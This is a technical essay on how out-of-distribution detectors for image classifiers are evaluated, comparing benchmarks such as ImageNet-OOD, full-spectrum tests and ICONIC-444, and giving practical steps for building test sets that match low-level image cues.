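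Some parts of an input carry little information about its category but still strongly affect its likelihood. In a picture of a handwritten digit, for example, most pixels are black background. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) found that such background statistics strongly affected generative models of both images and bacterial DNA.

The paper's correction uses a second generative model, trained on randomly altered copies of the training data. The alterations destroy much of the meaningful content but leave the general background statistics. The score is then

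$$\log p(x) - \log p_{\text{background}}(x).$$

If background and content are independent, the likelihood is the product of a background part and a content part, and subtracting the second model's log-likelihood cancels the background part. Serrà and colleagues note that this works only if both models capture the background equally well. Their method replaces the second model with a file compressor and needs no extra training.

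The same distinction applies to text. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021), which examines 14 pairs of datasets, separates semantic features, which are closely related to the label, from background features, which are not. If a classifier trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones is given book reviews, words of praise such as "best" and "beautifully" remain much the same, but words about books replace words about films. In the paper's terms, this is a background shift. A semantic shift happens when the new texts belong to classes the classifier never learned.

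A detector could separate film reviews from book reviews almost perfectly by vocabulary. Under the category-based definition, flagging the book reviews would be a mistake, because they fall into the same categories as the film reviews, positive and negative. Real pairs of datasets often differ in both category and background features, so the paper classifies each pair by the more prominent difference. This makes the results easier to interpret, but a pair labelled "semantic" may still contain background cues.

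### What a high score is supposed to show

The argument against giving credit for these cues has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Researchers read a high benchmark score as a sign that a detector can notice new categories.
2. A detector can get a high score without that ability.
3. A high score is therefore not enough to show that a detector has the ability.

The smoothness score is enough to prove the second premise, since it cannot recognise anything and still did well on the resized LSUN images. The conclusion does not establish whether a particular detector relies on such cues, which would require further experiments.

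The first premise is easier to dispute, because many papers introduce OOD detection as a way to make systems safer. Someone running such a system may want to know about any unusual input, whatever cue reveals it. A covered camera produces black images, and a badly adjusted X-ray machine produces blurred ones. Both deserve attention even though neither involves a new category. On this view, a detector that flags images for blur or odd backgrounds is working as it should, and a benchmark that gives it no credit for doing so is too strict.

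This objection is strong when the classifier can't handle the unusual input, but much weaker when it would have given the right answer. For example, a hospital's new scanner may make all its X-rays look slightly different. If the detector flags every one, doctors have to review them all, and the classifier is useless even if its diagnoses are still correct. The usual benchmarks can't reveal this problem because their ID images come from the same source as the training images.

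### Known categories in an unfamiliar style

Full-spectrum detection counts restyled or corrupted images of known categories as ID, so a detector has to accept them while still flagging new categories. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) introduced the idea in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* because they think treating every change of appearance as OOD contradicts a main goal of machine learning, which is to generalize beyond the training data.

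In one benchmark, a classifier is trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, and SVHN's house numbers count as ID because both datasets show the digits 0 to 9. In the standard CIFAR benchmarks, SVHN is OOD. In another benchmark, a classifier is trained to find COVID-19 in chest X-rays from a single image bank in Valencia. Positive X-rays from two other sources are ID, while X-rays of bones and CT scans are near-OOD. A detector that responds mainly to the look of images from a particular machine would do badly on this benchmark.

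Zhang and colleagues applied the idea to ImageNet-1K in OpenOOD v1.5. The near-OOD AUROC of most detectors fell by more than 10 points. The table shows near and far AUROC, in that order, for three detectors on a ResNet-50. SHE compares an image's features with stored features from the training images.

| Detector | Standard test | Full-spectrum test |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02 / 85.23 | 60.79 / 72.32 |
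| GradNorm | 72.96 / 90.25 | 62.70 / 83.49 |
| SHE | 73.78 / 90.92 | 61.21 / 83.04 |

MSP has the best near score of the three on the standard test and the worst on the full-spectrum test. Both tests use the same OOD images, so the fall in near scores comes entirely from the added ID images, which the detectors often rate as no more familiar than images of new categories.

Zhang and colleagues give two reasons why a detector is at fault if it flags a known category because the style is unfamiliar. First, a person asked to sort dogs from cars wouldn't call an oddly drawn dog a new kind of thing. Second, if a system declines to classify whatever the detector flags, it loses the benefit of a classifier that can cope with unfamiliar styles.

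The second reason applies only when the classifier labels the image correctly. Adding the restyled and corrupted images to the ID set lowers the ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.18% to 54.35%. If a detector flags a sketch that the classifier would get wrong, this test counts an error, although most users would be glad of the warning. Full-spectrum results therefore answer part of the objection by showing that detectors don't reliably separate new categories from new styles, but they don't show how many of the false alarms would be useful.

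Training can reduce the problem. With AugMix training, SHE's full-spectrum near score rises from 61.21% to 69.66%. MOS, which arranges the categories in two levels, has the smallest drop of any detector, from 72.85% on the standard near test to 66.17% on the full-spectrum one. It scores below MSP on the standard test but more than five points above it on the full-spectrum test.

Yang, Zhou and Liu tried to remove style from the score. Their detector, SEM, subtracts the log-likelihood of an image's style from the log-likelihood of its overall features. It measures style by the average and spread of each channel in the network's first layer. The background and complexity corrections use the same kind of subtraction, and SEM depends on a similar assumption, that style and content are independent. This assumption often fails in photographs, where fish, for example, tend to appear against blue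 backgrounds.

### ImageNet-OOD

The opposite approach is to leave the ID images unchanged and find OOD images that match them in style. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) does this for ImageNet-1K, using 31,807 images from 637 categories. All of them come from ImageNet-21K, so the ID and OOD images were collected in the same way.

They began by removing the 1,000 training categories and everything above or below them in WordNet. "Frozen dessert" was removed, for example, because it includes ice cream. They also removed every kind of organism, because WordNet mixes biological groups with everyday ones. Its "herbivore" category contains pictures of cattle, a training category, but the hierarchy doesn't link the two.

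A classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles might in effect learn to separate animals from vehicles, so it would be unclear whether a cat is a new category or an unusual example of an old one. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky therefore also broadened each training category as far as they could without merging it with another, and excluded anything that fell inside the broadened categories.

They then spent 20 hours choosing categories by hand, looking at 50 random images from each candidate. This removed pairs of categories that are far apart in WordNet but look the same in photographs. For example, nearly every picture labelled "aqualung" shows a scuba diver, which is a training category. They removed mislabelled images in a final six-hour review.

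The resulting set is a cleaner test of new categories than most, but it contains no unfamiliar animals or plants, so it can't show whether a detector would flag a new species.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks and averaged the results. The table gives AUROC for six of the detectors. In the third column, the ID images are sketches of known categories instead of ordinary ImageNet photographs. In the last column, an image counts as ID only if the classifier labels it correctly.

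| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-OOD, with sketches as ID | ImageNet-OOD, only correct answers as ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 46.4% | 86.9% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 41.0% | 84.1% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 39.9% | 83.1% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 31.8% | 82.5% |
| ASH | 90.1% | 79.5% | 41.8% | 81.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.0% | 59.3% | 26.3% | 55.0% |

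On OpenImage-O, ASH beats MSP by 5.5 points and ViM beats it by 4.3. On ImageNet-OOD, neither beats MSP, and the best of the nine detectors leads it by less than one point. OpenImage-O comes from a different source than ImageNet, so some of the newer detectors' lead on it may come from differences in appearance. The two test sets also contain different categories, which could partly explain the smaller lead on ImageNet-OOD.

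The finding that newer detectors add almost nothing also depends on these networks, since ViM beat MSP on the near-OOD sets with a more recent network.

When the known categories are shown as sketches, every detector in the table has an AUROC below 50%, which means that it usually scores a photograph of an unknown category as more familiar than a sketch of a known one. MSP comes closest to 50%, so the newer detectors are more sensitive to this change of style than MSP, the method they were meant to improve on.

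A sketch may be further from the training data than a photograph of an unfamiliar object. To account for this, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky measured each image's distance to the closest ImageNet-1K image, using a network trained without labels on a separate photo collection. They compared ImageNet-OOD with ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of known categories. At similar distances, the energy score, ViM and ReAct still responded more strongly to the change of style than to new categories. This control depends on how well the network measures distance. The CLIP-based grid of IS-OOD, which found a larger effect for meaning than for appearance, has the same limitation.

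Another experiment used five ResNet-50 networks with random weights, which had not been trained on any images. The detectors still tended to flag blurred images as OOD and to accept noisy images and those in ImageNet-R, but they scored near chance on ImageNet-OOD. This shows that a network's structure alone is enough for detectors to respond to appearance, and it is good evidence that ImageNet-OOD has few simple low-level cues.

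A change too small to alter the classifier's answer can also affect some detectors more than others. Every detector tried scored a photograph of an ostrich higher than 99% of the images in ImageNet-OOD. After a zoom into the photograph, the classifier still gave the right answer with 98% confidence. MSP still scored the photograph higher than 95.3% of the OOD images, but ViM scored it higher than only 61.6%. This is a single example, chosen to illustrate the point.

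### Three aims for a detector

The last column of the table above reflects a different view of what detection is for. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, note that most papers justify OOD detection as a way to catch a classifier's mistakes but then test whether detectors can tell two datasets apart. They want detectors to flag all of the classifier's mistakes, whatever the cause.

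The table compares this aim with the two others, using a CIFAR-10 classifier as the example.

| Input | Flag new categories only | Flag any shift | Flag the classifier's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph of a cat, classified correctly | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Ordinary photograph of a cat, classified as a dog | Accept | Accept | Flag |
| Sketch of a cat, classified correctly | Accept | Flag | Accept |
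| Sketch of a cat, classified as a dog | Accept | Flag | Flag |
| Photograph of a leopard | Flag | Flag | Flag |

All three aims require the detector to flag the leopard. They differ only in how it should treat images of known categories, so a test can't distinguish between them unless it includes restyled images or treats misclassified ones separately.

The aim of detecting only new categories suits a system that collects examples of unfamiliar things to learn them later. It also gives every classifier the same test, because whether an image's category is new doesn't depend on the model. But it ignores most of the mistakes a classifier makes in ordinary use, including confident ones about known categories.

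**Any shift.** *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) aims to detect changes in appearance, such as blur and fog, in images from ImageNet-200. This is useful for monitoring equipment, where the goal is to find a dirty lens, but it is difficult. When the paper's generative model used likelihood as its score, the AUROC was 25.8%, so corrupted images usually received higher likelihoods than clean ones.

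The larger difficulty is deciding how much an image must change before a detector should flag it. No two photographs have exactly the same lighting, and Jaeger and colleagues argue that what counts as an outlier is highly subjective when only appearance changes. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) adds that different shifts call for different responses. A noisy image may need cleaning up, whereas a new category needs a new label. If the detector raises the same flag for both, the operator has to work out what happened.

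Scoring detectors on how well they flag the classifier's errors is closest to what most users want from a safety feature, but it makes comparisons harder. A detection method that changes the classifier also changes which images count as errors. It could even improve its score by causing extra errors that are easy to detect.

Jaeger and colleagues avoid this with the area under the risk–coverage curve, or AURC. The tester accepts images one at a time, from the most confident prediction to the least, calculates the error rate among the accepted images after each one, and averages these rates. If four answers in order of confidence are right, right, wrong and right, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, and the AURC is 14.6%. If the wrong answer comes last, the AURC is 6.3%. Lower is better, and both a more accurate classifier and a better confidence ranking reduce it.

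The next table shows AURC for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100. In the row for missing subcategories, the classifier learns broad groups, with one category left out of each during training. In the rows for new categories, Jaeger and colleagues exclude CIFAR-100 images that the classifier gets wrong, so that the result reflects only the new categories.

| Test | MSP | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
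| Ordinary test images | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Corrupted images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| Missing subcategories | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| New categories: CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New categories: TinyImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| New categories: SVHN | 45.6% | 47.0% |

Mahalanobis does better on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, but MSP does better wherever the images belong to known categories. Across all the datasets, no method from the literature beat the softmax baselines over the full range of errors. Similarly, on ImageNet-OOD, the maximum logit beats MSP by 0.7 points at finding new categories but loses by 2.8 points when misclassified images must also be flagged. It gains its small lead by giving higher scores to ID images that the classifier gets wrong, whereas a user worried about mistakes would want those images to score lower.

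Rounding may have put MSP at a disadvantage in many comparisons. At the usual 32-bit precision, computers round many softmax values to exactly 1, so confident answers get the same score. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit precision raised MSP's AUROC from 85.9% to 94.9% for separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

For a classifier in use, flagging errors is the most sensible of the three aims, with the type of shift reported as well where the operator can act on it. The objection about unusual inputs is therefore partly right, since a detector can be useful without identifying why an image is strange. But this doesn't justify the usual interpretation of benchmark scores. A detector should be credited for noticing blur only if it is shown to flag the blurred images the classifier gets wrong and accept the ones it gets right.

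### Can a classifier's own features reveal new categories?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, go further and argue that better test sets won't solve the problem. A classifier trained to separate cats from dogs doesn't need to learn what distinguishes both from aeroplanes, so it may classify an aeroplane confidently. Detectors that use its logits measure how uncertain it is between known labels, and detectors that use its features measure how unusual those features are. Neither directly measures whether the image belongs to a new category.

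In their simplest demonstration, Li and colleagues trained a network to classify CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. When they used dogs as the OOD category, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 53.7%, because the features of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats.

For ImageNet-1K, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both ID and OOD images, which no real detector could do. They call the remaining error "irreducible" for any method that uses those features. They also found that keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for detecting ImageNet-OOD worked poorly on Textures and iNaturalist, so choosing them requires knowing what the OOD images will be.

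Low confidence is also an unreliable cue, because some ImageNet photographs show several training categories and a classifier is rightly unsure which label to give them. The detectors separated these ID images from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%.

Common remedies only partly work. Li and colleagues added an "anything else" class to a classifier of keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as its examples. The new class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice. Outlier exposure improved detection in most of their tests on CIFAR-10 but lowered accuracy on restyled and corrupted images by more than 10%, a serious loss if the classifier has to keep working when appearances change.

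The criticism also applies to generative models, because a model that describes familiar data better can be worse at detecting unfamiliar data. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers scattered around 0 and unfamiliar ones are numbers scattered around 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. A model centred on 0 describes the familiar numbers perfectly, but it rates −2 and 2 as equally unfamiliar, and its AUROC is 85.5%. A model centred far below 0 describes the familiar numbers very badly, but it ranks lower numbers as more familiar, which gives an AUROC of 92.1%, the best possible.

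Some of Li and colleagues' evidence is weaker than it looks. They report that detectors perform at about chance on the "striped" class of Textures, but many of those pictures show zebras, which are a training category. They also treat it as a failure that detectors for a text classifier accept more than 95% of the examples in the SNLI dataset. The classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and SNLI uses the same three labels, so accepting those examples is correct under the category-based definition.

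"Irreducible" is also too strong a word, since a curved boundary might separate features that a linear classifier can't. For DINOv2, a large network trained without labels on images from the internet, the remaining error on ImageNet-OOD was only a little over 5%. Its features therefore contained most of the information needed to detect the new categories, even though existing detectors didn't fully use it.

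A defender of current methods can also reply that an indirect measure may still be useful. A classifier with 1,000 categories has to learn much more about how objects differ than one with three, which can ignore almost everything about an image. MSP's average of 79.8% on ImageNet-OOD is far above chance, on a test where untrained networks gave the detectors almost no useful information. The same outputs may contain more information than MSP uses. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports consistent gains over MSP and the maximum logit from a score that subtracts the average of the next-largest logits from the largest one.

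Li and colleagues want researchers to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, that probability depends on how likely the input is under both the other distribution and the familiar one, so any method of estimating it needs some assumption about what unknown inputs look like. Serrà and colleagues' correction already makes such an assumption, using a general-purpose compressor as its model of all other inputs. It corrected the absurd result on house numbers, but CIFAR-100 remained hard to detect because a compressor does not represent categories.

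## How to build a test set that removes overlap and matches low-level cues

Testing whether a detector notices new categories requires OOD images that contain no ID categories and otherwise match the ID images. A perfect match is impossible, but the steps below come close and show how large the remaining differences are.

### Settle what is known before collecting images

The first step is to list the known categories and write a rule for doubtful cases. Otherwise, the tester may decide those cases after seeing which ones the detector got wrong.

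Class names alone aren't precise enough to identify overlap. CIFAR-10's "truck" covers only big trucks, and according to the dataset's documentation, a pickup is neither a truck nor an automobile. Read literally, that makes pickups OOD, but few people would call it a failure if a classifier labelled a pickup as a truck. Bitterwolf and colleagues used a safer rule for NINCO, leaving out any class that fits some reasonable reading of a known category's name. This excludes some interesting hard cases, but the remaining errors are real.

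Before running any detector, the tester then picks near and far classes by a criterion that somebody else could apply, such as "land mammals are near and furniture is far". Otherwise the detectors' mistakes can affect which classes count as near. Taking the same number of images from each class stops a few large classes from dominating the score.

### Remove overlaps by label, then by eye

The tester compares labels first because this takes little work. The comparison includes synonyms and broader and narrower terms, since matching exact words misses many overlaps. Bitterwolf and colleagues found "pickle" and "analytical balance" in an OOD set for ImageNet-1K, which already has categories for cucumber and scale.

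The second step is to look at the images, because a label doesn't list what is in the background. Tack and colleagues left parking meters, among other categories, out of their replacement ImageNet set for CIFAR-10. Parking meters aren't a CIFAR-10 category, but they usually stand next to cars.

If the set is too large to check in full, the tester can check a random sample and publish the share of contaminated images. If a sample of 300 contains no contaminated images, the true share is probably below 1%.

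### Use one source and one way of processing

Collections differ in their cameras, websites and photographers' habits, so the ID and OOD images should come from the same collection where possible. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* shows why with a network trained on four CIFAR-10 categories. In the early layers, the strongest responses to the other six categories were much the same as those to the four training categories, and differences appeared only in later layers. House numbers from SVHN produced very different responses in the early layers, although some of that difference faded later.

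It is then safest to run both sets through one script that decodes, crops and resizes the images and saves them in a lossless format such as PNG. Using the same resizing function may not be enough, because it can handle different input types differently. Older versions of PyTorch's resizing function, for example, averaged pixels properly when given a Pillow image but not, by default, when given an array of numbers.

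Processing all the images identically can't undo earlier processing. A photograph that a website compressed heavily keeps some of the damage after the tester saves it again at high quality. Researchers who train networks to recognise AI-generated images have a similar problem. *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection* (2025) describes earlier work in which the real and generated images differed in JPEG compression and size. Matching the two sets pixel by pixel still left differences in frequency, meaning the balance of fine and coarse detail.

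### Run detectors that can't recognise anything

The next step is to test how well the two sets can be separated without recognising objects. For every image, the tester records the file size after lossless compression, a measure of sharpness such as total variation, and the average colour. The tester then uses each measurement alone as a detector, and its AUROC should be close to 50%. An AUROC far below 50% is also a problem, because reversing the detector's scores would separate the sets well.

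There is no agreed threshold for how close to 50% the smoothness score's AUROC should be. With 10,000 images on each side, chance moves the AUROC by about 0.4 points, so the score's 52.1% on CIFAR-100 reflects a tiny but real difference. Its 95.7% on the old resized LSUN files shows a serious fault in that test set.

Some low-level differences, such as the color of oranges, come from the categories themselves, and choosing different photographs won't remove them. The tester can select OOD images whose file sizes match those of the ID images, but this may remove most of the cups on plain backgrounds and change which categories the test covers. If a difference has to stay, the results table should include the simple detector's score next to the real detectors' scores.

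### Why one chance score is not enough

Suppose every ID image has a sharpness between 90 and 110, half the OOD images are below 50, and half are above 150. A detector that flags low sharpness gets an AUROC of 50%, because it ranks half the OOD images below all the ID images and half above them. A detector that scores images by their distance from the average ID sharpness gets 100%.

Two cues can also separate the sets in combination when neither does so alone. If the ID images are either sharp and colourful or blurred and grey, and the OOD images are either sharp and grey or blurred and colourful, then sharpness and colour each score 50% alone, but together they separate the sets perfectly. A neural network could learn the combination.

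Something like the first case happened with real images. Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, built a detector that uses only how common each pixel's colour values are in CIFAR-10. They measured its average precision. To compute this, one sorts the images from least to most familiar, notes at each OOD image the share of images so far that are OOD, and averages those shares. A random detector scores roughly the share of OOD images in the test, which is about 50% when the two sets are the same size.

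| OOD set | Average precision of the pixel-colour detector |
|---|---|
| Resized LSUN | 99.8% |
| Resized iSUN | 99.2% |
| Resized TinyImageNet | 99.0% |
| Cropped TinyImageNet | 96.8% |
| Cropped LSUN | 58.1% |

Most of the cropped LSUN images are patches of nearly uniform colour and texture, and a detector that measured only the strength of the edges in each image reached about 87.5%. The colour detector probably missed these images because their colours lie well inside CIFAR-10's range, so a tester who had run only that check might have accepted them.

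The tester can use the images removed for overlap as a further control, because they show known categories but come from the OOD source. If a detector flags most of the airliners removed from ImageNet but accepts CIFAR-10's aeroplanes, it is probably responding to the source. The comparison isn't exact, since airliners are only one kind of aeroplane, but it covers cues that nobody thought to measure.

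### Report each set, and tune on a different one

Scores for each OOD set should appear separately, along with the number of images, the processing script and the results of the simple checks. An average can hide the fact that one detector scores well on a set because of a single cue.

Any OOD images used to adjust the detector must come from a different dataset than the OOD test images. Holding back part of the same dataset is not enough. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* shows this by comparing two ways of fitting a detector. The first trains the detector on half of an OOD dataset and tests it on the other half. The second trains it only on other OOD datasets. The table shows the average AUROC of a linear detector fitted to the networks' features, alongside a score that uses no OOD images.

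| ID dataset | Fitted on the same OOD dataset | Fitted on other OOD datasets | No OOD images used |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 98.9% | 91.7% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.5% | 74.7% | 80.8% |

Most of the apparent gain came from learning what a particular dataset looks like. On CIFAR-100, the fitted detector did worse on an unfamiliar dataset than the score that used no OOD images. Choosing a single constant on OpenOOD's validation set did not inflate results in this way, so ordinary tuning of one setting seems safe.

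### A worked example for CIFAR-10

CIFAR-100 is a good source for both a near and a far set because it comes from the same larger collection as CIFAR-10 and its images are also 32×32. It has 100 classes in 20 groups of five, with 100 test images per class. The near set can consist of land mammals and vehicles, and the far set of flowers, food and household objects.

| | Near set | Far set |
|---|---|---|
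| CIFAR-100 groups | Large carnivores; large omnivores and herbivores; medium-sized mammals; small mammals; both vehicle groups | Flowers; fruit and vegetables; food containers; household electrical devices; household furniture |
| Classes to exclude | Pickup truck, wolf | None |
| Classes left | 28 | 25 |
| Images before the check by eye | 2,800 | 2,500 |
| Things to look for | Cars beside buses, dogs near cattle, lorry cabs labelled "tractor" | Cats and dogs on beds and couches, known categories on television screens |

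The tester removes wolves from the test set because a wolf and a husky can look the same at 32×32 pixels. Leopards, lions and tigers are a harder decision because people call them big cats. WordNet defines a cat as a feline that usually can't roar, which excludes all three, so the tester can keep them if that definition is adopted in advance.

The outdoor scenes are a poor choice for the far set because pictures of the sea may contain ships and pictures of roads may contain cars. The tester can use some of the remaining groups, such as insects and fish, to choose detector settings.

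Neither set needs resizing, which is the main advantage of this design. CIFAR-10 is available only at 32×32, so nobody can resize its original photographs with different software to match another collection.

A tester who also wants scenes can add LSUN as a third set, labelled "far, different source". The script should crop the central square of each photograph, shrink it to 32×32 with Pillow's bilinear method, which averages pixels properly, and save it as a PNG. The tester should never use the resized files from 2017.

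The tester then needs to run the file-size, sharpness and colour checks on each set separately. CIFAR-100 as a whole is close to chance on the smoothness score, but the far set probably isn't, because many cups and bottles stand in front of plain backgrounds. If the far set fails a check, the tester can match it to CIFAR-10 by file size and report the scores before and after matching.

STL-10 can serve as the control for the LSUN images. Nine of its ten categories are also in CIFAR-10, so the tester can shrink STL-10's cat and dog images with the script used for LSUN and compare them with CIFAR-10's. An AUROC well above 50% would mean that the detector responds to the source or the shrinking, although STL-10's cats may also differ in pose and framing.

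### Holding out classes of one dataset

A tester can avoid a second dataset by holding some classes out of training and using them as OOD. Ahmed and Courville recommend holding out each class in turn. For CIFAR-10, that means training ten classifiers, each on nine classes, and using the tenth as OOD.

The pixel-colour detector is nearly useless on this test, with an average precision of 11.2% where chance is 10%. MSP averaged 34.9%, ranging from 14.1% when cars were the unknown category to 49.1% when deer were. A single split could therefore have made MSP look much better or worse than its average, which is a good reason to repeat the experiment with different classes.

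Ahmed and Courville also built harder tests from groups of similar ImageNet categories.

| Group | Categories | Chance | MSP's average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hounds | 12 | 8.3% | 23.9% |
| Cars | 10 | 10.0% | 21.5% |
| Colubrid snakes | 9 | 11.1% | 18.6% |
| Spiders | 6 | 16.7% | 21.2% |
| Fungi | 6 | 16.7% | 42.6% |

Using one source doesn't remove every cue. In these images, people often hold ringneck snakes in their hands because the snakes are small, and race cars are usually on a race track. A detector could identify either class from its surroundings.

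The main drawback is that the task is smaller, and a detector that works well with a classifier for six spider categories may not work well with one for 1,000 categories. Each split also requires training a new network, and the held-out class must be excluded from the data used to fit the detector, or the detector will treat that class as in-distribution.

ImageNet-X reduces the first problem by keeping 500 known categories. Noda and colleagues grouped ImageNet-1K's categories under 558 parent categories, split each group in half, and balanced the two sides. They used a single dataset because a second one could bring in unintended changes in appearance.

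The average group has fewer than two categories, so at least 116 groups contain only one. Those categories have no sibling on the other side of the split and may be easier to detect than Great Pyrenees dogs are for a classifier trained on Dalmatians. Splitting by label also does not remove photographs that show categories from both halves, so someone still needs to check the images by eye.

ImageNet-X is the better choice for comparing detectors built on CLIP, because they need no new classifier. Testing an ordinary classifier on it requires training a 500-category network first. Yang and colleagues avoided this extra training with ImageNet-OOD, which keeps all 1,000 original categories and takes its out-of-distribution categories from the larger ImageNet collection.

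### Choosing images that fool a model

ImageNet-O also takes its images from that larger collection, but selects them for difficulty. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) removed the ImageNet-1K categories and ran a ResNet-50 on the remaining images. They kept images that the network assigned to a known category with high confidence, and graduate students then picked 2,000 clear ones by hand. The test uses 200 known categories, which the students memorised.

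The method is efficient because it discards images that a detector could detect from a simple cue. The remaining images were also hard for networks that were not used to select them, so their difficulty isn't due only to quirks of one ResNet-50.

MSP classifies an image as in-distribution when the network's confidence is high, so selecting images for high confidence keeps those that MSP gets wrong on this network and removes those it gets right. The selection does not filter images in this way for a detector that uses the network's features. This may partly explain why MSP trailed ViM on OpenOOD's first near sets for ImageNet-1K, which included ImageNet-O, but beat it on the later ones, which did not.

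Filtering by confidence probably also increases contamination, since a network may confidently predict "cucumber" because the image contains one. About a fifth of ImageNet-O images show a training category. It would be fairer to select images with several models and detectors, then exclude those models and detectors from the comparison.

### One camera for everything

The most thorough way to match the images is to take them all with the same equipment. For ICONIC-444, Krumpl and colleagues photographed each object once as it fell through their sorting machine, always against a blue background. They handled one class at a time and cleaned the machine between runs. The dataset has 3.1 million images, and 387 of its 444 classes are food.

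The known categories are one of four sets: 7 almond products, 12 varieties of wheat, 29 seeds and kernels, or 324 kinds of undamaged food. Near-OOD images come from the other food classes. Far-OOD images come from 51 non-food classes, such as glass and stones, and six more non-food classes are used for validation. Each near or far class contributes 500 images. An "extreme" group contains ordinary photographs from four public datasets, and a "synthetic" group contains artificial images that imitate faults such as camera failure.

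*Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (Han, He and colleagues, 2025) similarly divides 92 classes of images from Daya Bay in China into known, near and far sets. The 54 known classes include species worth monitoring, such as jellyfish that can clog a power station's cooling system. The near set has 26 related classes that are rarer or less important to monitor. The far set has 12 classes of bubbles, particles and body fragments. Seven ordinary datasets, including CIFAR-10 and SVHN, form a separate far group.

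The table gives AUROCs for both benchmarks. "Other sources" means the extreme group for ICONIC-444 and the seven ordinary datasets for plankton.

| Detector | ICONIC-444: near | ICONIC-444: far | ICONIC-444: other sources | Plankton: near | Plankton: far | Plankton: other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.9% | 85.9% | 81.0% | 94.4% | 93.5% | 87.6% |
| Energy | 77.6% | 84.7% | 69.3% | 94.7% | 87.5% | 94.1% |
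| Mahalanobis | 82.3% | 87.8% | 92.2% | 93.4% | 96.7% | 100.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 84.3% | 92.5% | 96.3% | 94.9% | 95.2% | 98.1% |
| ViM | 85.5% | 93.6% | 97.1% | 96.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |

On both benchmarks, ViM's lead over MSP is smallest on the near set and largest on images from other sources. It grows from 5.6 points to 16.1 on ICONIC-444, and from 1.9 to 12.4 on plankton. A tester who used only other datasets as OOD would greatly overestimate how much ViM helps to tell similar objects apart. Subject and source both change between these groups, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the extra lead comes from the camera.

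The best detector on ICONIC-444 used Gram matrices and scored 88.1% on the near set, 94.0% on the far set and 99.99% on the extreme group. The last score is weak evidence, because a check for a blue background would probably do about as well. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known images, the detector still wrongly accepted 35.7% of near images. Krumpl and colleagues argue that throwing away 5% of good food is already too much, but with the threshold set to accept 99% of known images, the share of near images wrongly accepted rose to 54.6%.

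Images taken with the same camera can still differ in low-level cues. Krumpl and colleagues cropped images to between 256×256 and 1,024×1,024 pixels, depending on how large the objects in each class can be, and later resized every crop to 256×256. Images of large objects therefore shrink up to fourfold per side, while others may not shrink at all, which could make sharpness or noise differ between classes. A sharpness check would show whether this matters.

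The plankton scores are all somewhat too high because Han and colleagues trained nine kinds of network and reported each detector's result on the one where it performed best on the OOD test images. The test set also needs a rule for whether body fragments count as OOD, since a piece of jellyfish arguably still belongs to a known category.

Both collections cover narrow subjects, so a detector that sorts wheat well may do poorly on street scenes. Few teams can afford to photograph three million objects. But for a factory or a monitoring station with one fixed camera, a test of this kind is far more useful than another score on CIFAR-10.

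### When new categories come with new cameras

One objection to matched test sets is that real systems rarely encounter matched data. A new species may turn up at a newly installed camera, and the first patients with a new disease may come from a hospital with a different scanner. The change of equipment then helps a detector notice the new category, and a matched test removes that cue.

The objection is right that a matched score doesn't predict how often a detector will catch new categories after installation. But an unmatched score doesn't predict this well either, because the same detector may also flag every known animal at the new camera. The solution is to vary the category and the camera separately.

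Noda and colleagues provide data for this from iWildCam, a collection of photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. They treat 91 kinds of animal as known, and 90 other kinds, plus pictures with no animal, as unknown.

| | Camera locations like those in training | New camera locations |
|---|---|---|
| **Known animals** | 3,801 images | 14,526 images |
| **Unknown categories** | 4,353 images | 28,265 images |

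Comparing the two cells in the first column tests for new categories alone. Comparing the two cells in the top row tests sensitivity to location, and a detector of new categories should score about 50% there. Comparing the top-left and bottom-right cells gives the case in the objection, where category and location both change.

Noda and colleagues pool the cells into one score instead. New locations account for 87% of the unknown images but only 79% of the known ones, so a detector that responded only to new locations would score about 54%. This bias is small, but scoring the four cells separately would avoid it.

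Adding restyled and corrupted images to both sides of ImageNet-X made all nine CLIP-based detectors worse, with NegPrompt falling from 81.0% to 75.1%, but hardly changed their order (rank correlation 0.90). On iWildCam, however, NegPrompt was the worst of the nine at 57.6%, and NegLabel, which had been among the weaker detectors on ImageNet-X, was the best at 78.7%. The animals, the photographs and the cameras all differ from ImageNet's, so it isn't clear which difference changed the ranking.

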